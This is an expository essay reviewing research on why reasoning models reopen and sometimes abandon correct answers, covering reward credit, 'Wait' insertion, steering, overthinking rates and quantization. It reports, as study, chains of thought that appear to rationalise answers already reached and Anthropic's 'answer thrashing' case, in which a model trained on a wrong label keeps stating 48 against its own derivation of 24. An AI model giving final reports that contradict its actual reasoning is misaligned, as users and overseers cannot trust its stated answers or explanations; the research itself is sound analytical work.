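Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer. That fits the 5% but not the 28%, since heavy damage to those steps overturned more than a quarter of the answers. The model would not normally write a chain with half its numbers wrong, so the 28% is weak evidence about ordinary checks. It does show that later errors can still change a settled answer. An explicit admission of error seems to be far more powerful than scattered wrong digits, since a single sentence was usually enough to overturn the answer in the experiment with planted self-corrections described earlier.

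The experiment also leaves out the chains in which reasoning was least likely to affect the answer, because the researchers dropped every case that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) included such cases. It tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model, and compared forced answers and probes with the judgement of another model that read only the written reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, forced answers and probes revealed the final answer long before the text did. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the three methods rose more nearly together, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was working the answer out as it wrote. How much of a chain explains an answer already reached therefore depends on how hard the question is for the model.

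Boppana and colleagues also counted visible changes of mind, such as backtracking and reconsidering, in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the general-knowledge questions. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence from beginning to end. About 2.0% of the steps in those responses were changes of mind, compared with 4.5% in the others. The researchers take this as a sign that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports their interpretation, but uncertainty can hardly explain the 2.0%, because the probe detected almost none in those responses.

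## Why reasoning models reopen answers they have already reached

Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote that it was changing its answer even when a probe showed the same answer throughout. Training probably explains some of these cases, because it can reward a habit of checking regardless of whether a particular check is needed.

### How training gives credit to a check

Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from DeepSeek, describes an unusually simple case, in which the company trained a base model, which had learned only to continue text, directly on mathematics, coding and logic problems. This model, R1-Zero, earned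 reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The reward did not depend on the length or quality of the reasoning.

R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question, and the training method compared their rewards. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its credit is

$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

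Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. Each correct response gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The credit applies to the whole response, so if a correct response contains a paragraph that starts with "Wait" and merely confirms an earlier result, the update makes that paragraph more likely, along with the steps that solved the problem.

Over many responses, the credit for useless paragraphs should average out, because they also appear in wrong responses. This leaves the effect of checking on accuracy, the $\Delta$ of the earlier formula. If checks correct more answers than they spoil, training strengthens them. An outcome reward doesn't discourage checks that never change an answer unless there is also a penalty for length.

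An outcome reward does discourage harmful retractions if the program marks the answers correctly. If 15 of 16 responses are correct and the other one abandons its correct answer during a recheck, that response gets a credit of −3.87. But if all 16 are correct, each reward equals the mean and no response gets any credit. Training on the easiest questions, where checking is least useful, therefore doesn't teach the model to check less.

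This argument is an inference from the design of the reward, and DeepSeek's observations fit it but do not test it. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that it took as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

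Some of this increase may have other causes. Longer responses have more room for such words, and two of the ten, "but" and "however", often have nothing to do with checking. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, around the time "wait" became common.

The paper's best-known example is an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero interrupts its work on an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over. The algebra shown in the paper before the interruption contains no mistake, although DeepSeek presents the moment as the model learning to rethink.

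### Where the habit comes from

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes at least occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers gave the same training to two base models with 3 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama. Both scored similarly low at first, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at 30%.

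The researchers used another model to search the responses for four behaviours, including verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails). Qwen already did both before the training, while Llama seldom did either. The researchers then briefly trained Llama on worked examples of the behaviours before giving it the same reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples of equal length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the improvement did not come from the extra length.

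Llama did just as well when every worked example was wrong as when the examples were correct, as long as they displayed the behaviours. After priming with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

A model can therefore learn the form of checking from examples in which the checking failed. Countdown also suits the habit very well. First attempts usually miss the target, and the model can check each one with simple arithmetic, so it has many errors to repair and few correct answers to spoil. Gandhi and colleagues expect the most useful behaviours to differ between tasks. A model that learns the habit where checks are reliable may also apply it to questions where they are not, but the Countdown experiments do not show whether this happens.

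### Prolonging the reasoning with "Wait"

Researchers can also trigger a check from outside, even when nothing suggests the answer is wrong. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. By their own grading, only 53.6% of these answers were correct. They kept the incorrect ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. This choice is consistent with the Countdown result with wrong examples.

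When the trained model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the end marker and inserted "Wait" instead. In the paper's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After the inserted "Wait", it counts again and finds three.

The researchers compared several ways of making the model continue, each applied twice per question:

| What the software did | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) |
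|---|---|---|---|
| let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| blocked the end, added no word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Adding "Wait" worked best, but the model solved only one more AIME problem and four more science questions than when it was allowed to stop. The paper's headline gain on AIME, from 50% to 57% with more insertions, is two problems out of 30. When the software made the model continue without adding a word, the model gave 14 fewer correct answers on MATH500.

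Inserting "Wait" more times does not reliably help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at six insertions and that too many could send the model into a loop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the same model's performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth.

### A signal before the word appears

When a model writes "Wait" on its own, something in its internal activity must make the word likely. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for that activity in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. At each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations at positions shortly before the model backtracked, then subtracted the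 average over its reasoning in general. The difference is a direction, a pattern of change in the activations. They could steer the model by adding this direction to its activations as it wrote.

Adding the direction made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction worked best when the researchers derived it from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. It seems to represent something more abstract that leads to backtracking a little later, since it did not simply raise the score of the word "Wait".

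Ward and colleagues then recomputed the direction by running the base model, which had never been trained to reason, on the same text. This version worked almost as well in the reasoning model, but neither version caused any backtracking in the base model. They conclude that the base model already represented the relevant concept, and that reasoning training connected it to backtracking. This agrees with the Countdown result that training builds on what a model already has, although here the base model had the internal signal without the behaviour.

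The direction explains only part of the model's backtracking. It was active in much of the text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. The researchers also noticed that adding random noise to the activations made "Wait" more frequent while the text stayed coherent, though the effect was weaker than the direction's. This suggests that a disturbance unrelated to any error can make the model reopen an answer. The researchers studied only one reasoning model.

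### Signs of a correct answer inside the network

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations show when its answer is correct in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. A model would need this information to reopen only its wrong answers. They split chains of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", had another model mark the answer in each part as right or wrong, and trained probes to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the part.

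Researchers commonly measure such a probe by how often it scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one, where guessing would achieve 50%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 80% to 84% on three sets of mathematics problems and 67% on logic puzzles. Two probes trained on mathematics reached only 56% and 63% on the logic puzzles. The probes may therefore have picked up signs of correctness specific to mathematics, a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

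Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to decide when the same model should stop. When they accepted the first answer that the probe rated at least 90% likely to be correct, the model wrote 19% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 88.6%, the same as with the full reasoning. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%.

The researchers conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information efficiently. The result also fits the argument about credit. Omitting the text did not change overall accuracy, so an outcome reward would have done little to train the model to leave it out. However, a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the part of the network that produces "Wait" has access to it.

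Some models reason in their activations without writing the steps out, and they change their answers too. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three steps before another led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question in meaning, so it abandoned a correct answer in at most 28%. The paper attributes the higher accuracy to the reversals, but the two groups contained different questions, and only 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer.

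### Momentary belief

Yang and Jia's study of ordinary chatbots gives the most detailed account of what makes a model take back an answer. They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, like the New York politician in the earlier example. The other names a celebrity's parent and asks for a child of that parent.

The researchers built a separate test set for each model. They collected the model's answers, then asked it follow-up questions in a new session, such as where the person it had named was born. A wrong answer entered the set only if the model's replies contradicted it, and a correct answer only if all the replies supported it. A larger model then judged whether the tested model retracted the answer when it continued writing.

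The three small models retracted only 11% to 26% of these recognisable errors on the profession questions and 1.5% to 15% on the celebrity questions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters retracted 53% on the profession questions.

To find out why the models retracted so few errors, the researchers trained probes on general trivia and science questions, half of them paired with wrong answers. The probes learned to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones using the model's activations just after the answer. On the new test sets, they were poor at detecting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia therefore take the probe's output as a measure of the model's momentary belief, meaning its internal assessment of an answer as it writes it, which can differ from what it would say if asked separately. This belief is not the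 same as confidence, since three measures of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than guessing.

They then tested whether belief causes retraction. They subtracted the average activations for wrong trivia answers from those for correct ones, then added or removed the resulting direction at the last token of the model's answer. The table gives the results for the profession questions. The paper does not list the figures for correct answers, but they can be calculated from its published precision and recall by assuming that half of the answers in each set were correct. The published numbers are consistent with that assumption.

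| Model | Wrong answers retracted: normal / steered to "wrong" / steered to "correct" | Correct answers retracted: normal / steered to "wrong" / steered to "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% / 92.7% / 0.7% | 2.8% / 87.0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% / 83.6% / 1.3% | 1.5% / 81.9% / 0% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% / 76.2% / 0.2% | 0.2% / 70.2% / 0% |

The effect also appeared in mathematics, though less clearly. The researchers took 188 of the Llama model's wrong solutions to school problems and steered the model at the point of the first mistake. Steering towards "wrong" led to a correct final answer in 37.8% of cases. Steering towards "correct" should have discouraged corrections, but it still led to a correct final answer in 17.6%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from simply disturbing the model, as with the random noise in the backtracking experiments.

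Belief affects retraction in two ways. First, it affects whether the model stops after giving an answer. Without steering, the Llama model ended its reply immediately after the answer in 74% of cases. Steering it towards "wrong" reduced this to 0.2%, and the model went on to add details such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the mistake. Stopping less often cannot fully explain the effect, because the Qwen model almost never stopped there even without steering.

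The second way involves attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. Its weights set how much each earlier token counts, and its values carry the information taken from that token. To rule out the effect of stopping, the researchers added the word "is" after the answer to make the model continue. They then copied individual components from a steered Llama model into an unsteered one. Copying some of the weights raised the share of wrong answers the unsteered model retracted from 57% to only 59%, while copying the values raised it to 98%, about as high as full steering did. Belief therefore seems to work mainly by changing the information that later tokens receive about the answer. On the celebrity questions, the values accounted for a smaller part of the effect.

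### When the signal of error is false

The steering experiments support the claim that a false signal of error can make a model withdraw a correct answer. The Llama model could confirm each correct answer when asked separately, yet it withdrew 87% of them after the researchers shifted its activations towards "wrong" without changing the question or the answer. Yang and Jia count an answer as withdrawn even if the model gives no other, so some of these withdrawals may not have replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

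The idea that such false signals also arise without steering and cause retractions is an inference. The probes detected correctness poorly, which shows that momentary belief is often mistaken, but in these tests this usually led the models to keep a wrong answer. Without steering, the three models withdrew at most 2.8% of their correct answers.

That figure depends on how soon the model stops. When the researchers added "is" after the answer, without any steering, the share of wrong answers that the Llama model retracted rose from 26% to 57%. By the same calculation as in the table, the share of correct answers that it retracted rose from 2.8% to about 12%. The added word was neutral, but it led to more retractions of correct answers because the model had to say something further about them.

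Training a model to judge its answers can have a similar effect. Yang and Jia fine-tuned the Llama model to state after each answer whether it was correct. The model's momentary belief then matched the facts more closely, and it rejected 85% of its wrong answers on the profession questions. But the published figures imply that it also rejected about 24% of its correct ones.

Reasoning models meet both conditions because they keep writing after they reach an answer and their training encourages them to assess it. They may therefore be more exposed to false signals than the chatbots in this study, which did not include reasoning models. A direct test would measure a reasoning model's momentary belief each time it reaches a correct answer, then check whether that belief was lower for the answers it later abandoned.

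## How often further reasoning loses a correct answer

A reasoning model may reopen an answer several times before it replies. The earlier formula for the change in accuracy covers one reopening, but a small extension covers several.

### A model with two states

Suppose an answer is either correct or wrong, and each reopening either leaves it as it is or moves it to the other state. As before, $H$ is the chance that a reopening spoils a correct answer and $R$ is the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If $p_t$ is the share of answers that are correct after $t$ reopenings, then

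$$p_{t+1} = (1-H)\,p_t + R\,(1-p_t)$$

If $H$ is 5% and $R$ is 30%, reopening each answer once lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when it starts at 90% and raises it by 12.5 points when it starts at 50%.

If the model keeps reopening its answers, accuracy settles at the level where the losses and gains cancel out:

$$p^* = \frac{R}{H+R}$$

With these rates, the level is about 86%. Each reopening closes 35% of the remaining gap to that level, so after ten reopenings, a model that started at 50% and one that started at 90% are both within half a percentage point of it.

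*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated the two rates, splitting self-correction into keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derived the same equation for repeated attempts at a single question. A model that starts above the long-run level declines towards it, so the level is an upper bound, as the 2025 paper calls it, only for a model that starts below it. The derivation also assumes that only the latest answer carries over to each new round, which keeps the two rates constant. In a chain of thought, all the earlier attempts stay in the context, and a model that has confirmed 101 three times is probably less likely to abandon it on the fourth check.

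Zhang's experiments, in which models were given their own answers and told to reconsider, provide real values for the two rates. The table shows three models on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems. The last column is calculated from the formula, assuming the rates stay the same over many rounds.

| Model | Correct before | $H$ | $R$ | Correct after | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
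| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 92.2% | 91% |

The Llama model changed almost a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it still had the largest net gain because it started with so few correct answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost by far the smallest share of its correct answers, but that was still 31 answers, and it corrected only 27 wrong ones. About half of its first attempts hit a limit on reasoning tokens, so its figures may not apply to reasoning that ends naturally.

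The two-state model suggests that rechecking does the most damage on easy questions, where most answers are already correct. This assumes that $H$ and $R$ are the same for easy and hard questions, but a chatbot may be much less likely to spoil a correct answer to a question it finds easy.

### The first correct prefix

To measure losses inside a chain of thought, Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every prefix, meaning the part of the chain up to a given step. They included the empty prefix, which contains no reasoning. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the forced answer after step $i$ and $y$ is the correct answer, the first correct prefix ends at step

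$$\tau = \min\{\, i : \hat{y}_i = y \,\}$$

A chain shows harmful overthinking if it has such a prefix but ends with a wrong answer.

The main experiments covered five models that reason about images as well as text, on six benchmarks of diagrams, mathematical figures and general visual questions. On average, the models gave correct final answers to 66.5% of the questions, and gave a correct forced answer but a wrong final answer to another 10.1%. This loss rate was 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on AI2D, a set of diagram questions, and 23.3% for R1-VL on the harder MathVision. When at least one prefix led to the correct answer, the final answer was wrong for 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones.

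Caldarella and colleagues also express the loss as the accuracy a model would have if it stopped reasoning at the first prefix that gives a correct answer. This accuracy is always at least as high as the full chain's, because the full chain counts as one of the possible stopping points. A model couldn't stop there in practice, because finding that prefix requires the answer key.

Reasoning can raise overall accuracy even when the harm rate is high. It raised DualMind-VLM's accuracy from 40.1% to 49.7% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. On AI2D, where the model already answered 82.9% correctly without reasoning, reasoning added only 0.4 points. On another benchmark, reasoning lowered ThinkLite-VL's accuracy from 75.7% to 75.1%. The two-state model predicts small gains when accuracy is already high.

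The researchers repeated the test on two models with text-only questions:

| Model | Benchmark | Correct without reasoning | Correct with full reasoning | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA (science) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| InternS1 | GPQA (science) | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

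The AIME rows deserve little weight because the paper does not give their sample sizes, which may be small. The competition has 30 problems, and one attempt at each could not produce percentages such as 58.3% or 38.9%. Those figures would fit samples of only 12 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1.

After the first correct prefix, the chance that the forced answer was still correct fell quickly and levelled off at about 20% after roughly 100 further steps. That figure does not describe a typical chain, because only long chains have that many steps left, and models tend to write long chains when they find a question hard.

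### What goes wrong after the correct answer

Caldarella and colleagues also examined 4,842 harmful chains from the image experiments. For each one, they gave another model the last prefix with a correct forced answer and the complete chain, and asked it to classify the error introduced by the added text as visual, calculation or logical. Logical errors included changing an answer without new evidence.

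Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any combination of model and benchmark, and they often made up less than 10% of errors. Visual errors were more common on questions that required reading a picture closely, and reached 73.8% for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision. On MathVerse, logical errors were the largest group for every model and reached 70.9% for R1-VL. In one logical error, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

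Dropping a carry, as in the made-up example of adding 47, 38 and 16, therefore seems to be an unusual way to lose a correct answer, at least for questions about images. The three labels describe what is wrong with the new text but not why the model wrote it, so a logical error could come from an unlucky token, a trained habit of rechecking, or both.

### How much of the harm is luck

A forced answer can be right by luck, and a simple example shows how much this could inflate the harm rate. Imagine a program that picks one of four options at random each time it has to answer. If researchers read its answer ten times, the last answer is wrong with a probability of 3/4, and at least one of the nine earlier answers is correct with a probability of $1-(3/4)^9$. The measured rate of harmful overthinking would be

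$$\frac{3}{4}\left[1-\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{9}\right] \approx 69\%$$

The program never knew any answer, so it had nothing to lose.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that the harm rate was higher on free-form questions, and this is evidence against guessing as the only explanation. But the two groups contained different questions, and the free-form ones may have been harder or produced longer chains of reasoning with more places to read an answer.

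Luck can also affect answers to free-form problems. A model may be able to solve such a problem but get it right in only half of its attempts. If its chance of success stays at 50% throughout the chain and each reading is independent, ten readings will show harmful overthinking almost half the time, even though the later reasoning did no damage. Readings from one chain share much of their text, so real answers should vary less than this.

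Reading several answers at each point reduces the problem. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled 16 chains per question from each of six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain roughly every 256 tokens and generated 16 forced answers at each cut. Let $P(k)$ be the share of those answers that is correct at cut $k$, and let $n$ be the end of the chain. They define the accuracy loss as

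$$\max_k P(k) - P(n)$$

A single lucky answer now counts for only one-sixteenth. The average losses were:

| Benchmark | Form of the answer | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | mathematical expression | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | whole number | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | computer program | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | one of four options | 17.0 |

The multiple-choice benchmark had the largest loss here, which weakens Caldarella and colleagues' reply. The programming result shows that losses can also be substantial without a list of options.

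Luck still inflates the numbers somewhat, because the formula picks the best of many noisy estimates. When Guan and colleagues recalculated the average loss with only four answers per cut, it rose from 9.0 to 11.1 points. The loss was still falling between 12 and 16 answers per cut, so more answers would probably reduce it further.

As a rough calculation, if a model's true chance of answering correctly is 50% at each of the 23 or so cuts in an average GPQA chain, the best of the 23 estimates will be about 74% on average. The formula would then give a loss of 24 points even though the model's accuracy never changed. Models answer many GPQA questions correctly only some of the time, so luck could account for much of the 17-point loss. On MATH-500 they are right about 95% of the time, so luck can add little and the 1.8-point loss is more trustworthy.

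The loss is also small compared with what reasoning adds. Across the four benchmarks, forced answers were correct 36.3% of the time with no reasoning and 72.3% at the end of the chain.

### Whether forcing an answer changes it

A forced answer might also differ from what the model would have said if left alone. Caldarella and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly got the answer to the whole problem. They tried a second wording with one model on MathVision, and the estimated point in the reasoning at which a forced answer was first correct remained similar. But both wordings had the model announce that it had the answer, so the comparison does not test the effect of that announcement.

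In Guan and colleagues' data, forcing an answer had little effect on average accuracy at either end of the chain of reasoning, though it could still have changed individual answers. At the end, forced answers were correct 72.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the models' own replies. At the beginning, forced answers were correct 36.3% of the time, compared with 37.4% when an ordinary prompt asked for an answer without reasoning.

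The middle of the chain is harder to check. Forcing a reply seems to be safe if the model has just stated an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) stopped chains right after a stated answer and let the same model finish its reply. The reply gave a different answer in less than 0.5% of cases. But these were favourable cases, because they had selected chains that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times.

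A model forced to answer halfway through a calculation has to guess. If the guess is correct and the final reply is wrong, the model has not retracted an answer it had worked out. The harm rates from forced answers therefore include cases that are not retractions in the ordinary sense.

### Answers the model wrote itself

Kang and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their main analysis by counting only answers that appear in the written reasoning. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and the researchers compared each answer with the next.

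The models repeated their previous answer more than 90% of the time, so they seldom changed a correct answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a correct one. The share of cases in which a wrong answer became correct was mostly below 2%.

The effect on accuracy was small but usually positive. The table averages the published figures over the eight models.

| Benchmark | First stated answer correct | Final answer correct | Change in points |
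|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | +0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | +2.1 |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | +0.6 |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | +6.0 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | +3.8 |

Of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, 35 improved, two stayed the same and three got worse. The largest fall was 2.1 points, or seven of 332 chains, for an 8-billion-parameter model on AMC, another set of competition problems.

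These results do not support the prediction that easy questions suffer most. Accuracy rose more on MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, than on either AIME set. The models also revisited their answers more often on easy problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, stated an answer about seven times per chain on MATH-500 and about four times on AIME. The likely explanation is that $H$ is much lower on easy problems, so a model can check them repeatedly and lose very little.

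The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, lost a correct answer on at most 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems, since only 1.6% of its final answers were wrong. Its accuracy rose from 95.2% for the first stated answer to 98.4% for the final one.

There are two reasons for caution. First, people who checked 426 of the extracted answers judged about 94% of the extractions accurate. If the extracting model sometimes mistook an intermediate result for a first answer, the reasoning model would seem to have corrected a wrong answer, and the gains would look larger than they were. Second, comparing only first and final answers misses chains that start wrong, become correct and then go wrong again.

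As argued in the previous section, an outcome reward should strengthen the habit of checking if checks repair more answers than they spoil. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first stated answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from better first answers, and training may have done little to make the checks more accurate.

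Training on examples of successful correction did not help either. The researchers trained two small models on chains from Qwen3-8B and varied the share of problems whose example chain went from a wrong answer to a correct one. Whether this share was zero or 100%, the trained models followed a wrong answer with a correct one only about 4% to 6% of the time. This is a measured value of $R$ for a single step from one stated answer to the next, far below the 30% in the two-state example.

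### Compressed models lose more answers

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its internal numbers with fewer bits. This saves memory but makes every stored number slightly inaccurate. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues tested how quantization affects reasoning in five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

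They sorted the errors of the smallest model on the 500 problems of MATH-500 into four categories:

- **Overthinking**: the model reaches the correct solution somewhere in its reasoning but does not commit to it as its final answer.
- **Logical error**: the model misunderstands the problem or follows a wrong plan before reaching any correct solution.
- **Arithmetic error**: the plan is right, but a calculation goes wrong.
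- **Other**: for instance, the model invents a condition or gives its answer in the wrong format.

GPT-5 did most of the sorting, using instructions the researchers had adjusted until its labels matched human ones more than 95% of the time. At full precision, the tested model made 72 errors, of which 19 were overthinking. When compressed to 3 bits with one method, it made 265 errors, of which 139 were overthinking. The share of all problems on which it reached a correct solution but didn't keep it rose from 3.8% to 27.8%, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With another 3-bit method, it made only 39 overthinking errors.

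The measure doesn't count guesses the model never wrote down. But it is broader than harmful retraction, because it also includes chains of reasoning in which the model kept starting new approaches and never settled on an answer. The counts don't separate these cases from those in which the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

To find out where compression harmed the model, Lotfi and colleagues gave the full and compressed models identical text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The differences were largest for tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest for mathematical symbols. They were also largest where the full model was unsure what to write next. This resembles the effect of rounding on a server, which matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. It also fits Ward and colleagues' finding that random noise in a model's activations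 made "Wait" more frequent.

When the researchers lowered the scores of 50 words of hesitation in the 3-bit model, overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194, which supports the link between these words and the lost answers. Other errors rose by ten, so a few of the chains that no longer overthought may have failed in another way. But most of the improvement remained, which suggests that the model could have kept many of the correct answers it lost by reopening them.

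### Positive and negative flips

Another way to look for losses is to vary how much a model can reason. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning limit from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500 and compared the answers at neighbouring limits. They call a change from wrong to correct a positive flip and a change from correct to wrong a negative flip. If negative flips outnumber positive ones, more reasoning lowers accuracy.

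The terms are useful, but the paper's counts are not reliable. Its table of flips on AIME is supposed to show, for each token limit, all the flips between that limit and 16,000 tokens. The counts should therefore fall as the starting limit rises, reaching zero at 16,000 because no steps remain. Positive flips do fall, but negative flips rise from 31 to 83.

The published accuracies have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues tested 60 AIME problems at temperature 0, with one answer to each problem at each limit. Every accuracy should therefore be a multiple of 1/60 (about 1.67%), but none of the published figures is. The paper bases its claim that reasoning becomes harmful on AIME after about 7,000 tokens on these figures, so the claim is unsupported.

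### Larger and newer models

None of the studies reported here measured how often a current frontier model loses a correct answer in its reasoning. The largest model with usable results is DeepSeek-R1-0528, from 2025, and most of the others have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the tests on the leading closed models because OpenAI and Anthropic do not return the raw reasoning, which researchers need in order to cut it at a chosen step or count the answers in it.

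Final accuracy limits the harm rate, because a model can lose a correct answer only on a question it ends up getting wrong. A model that answers 98% of a set of questions correctly therefore has a harm rate of at most 2% on that set. The limit is much looser on problems that a frontier model still often fails, and the true rate could be anywhere below it.

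## When the working is right and the written answer is wrong

Anthropic can read the raw reasoning of its own models. In transcripts from training, it found a kind of reversal that a faulty recheck does not explain. The model repeatedly worked out the right answer but kept writing a different one when stating the result.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, includes one of these transcripts. The problem asks for the area $S$ of a triangle, and the model has reduced it to

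$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24. The model first writes 48 with a tick beside it. It then works out that (−12)(−2) is 24 and confirms that $S$ is 24, but gives 48 as its final answer. It remarks that it keeps writing 48 by accident, corrects itself, and writes 48 again. It soon starts writing in capitals and suggests that a demon has possessed it. In the solution at the end, it derives $S = 24$ on one line and puts 48 in the answer box on the next.

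Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing. Many of the retractions in the transcript are justified, because they withdraw the wrong number, 48. The overall result is still a harmful retraction, because the model had reached the correct answer, 24, and finished with 48.

The model could write 24 as its stated answer. It wrote 48 when "The answer is" came after an apology, but 24 when the same words came after a "NO" in capitals. Something was making 48 very likely at these points, but not certain.

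### Training on a wrong label

The likely source is a mistake in the training data. The problem was scored against an incorrect label, so the model earned a higher reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with this kind of error, and suggests that the model had memorised the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with its correct reasoning.

If Anthropic's training method is similar to DeepSeek-R1's, a wrong label could have a strong effect. Suppose 15 of 16 responses end in 24 and one ends in 48. If 48 is wrongly marked as correct, DeepSeek-R1's credit formula gives that one response +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. Training then strengthens both the answer 48 and any correct algebra that came before it.

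The working may have survived because the same algebra earns rewards on many correctly labelled problems, and a response can contain all of it and still end in 48. This problem differs from the others in its wording, so the easiest way for training to raise the reward is to link that wording directly to 48.

When the model states its answer, the working and the memorised link favour different tokens. Suppose the working adds 3 to the score of "24" and the link adds 4 to the score of "48". If the two tokens are otherwise equal, the softmax formula gives 48 a probability of 73% at temperature 1. The link still raises the score of 48 after the model withdraws that answer, because the problem is still in the context. The next attempt therefore starts with much the same odds, and the earlier 48s may make another one more likely.

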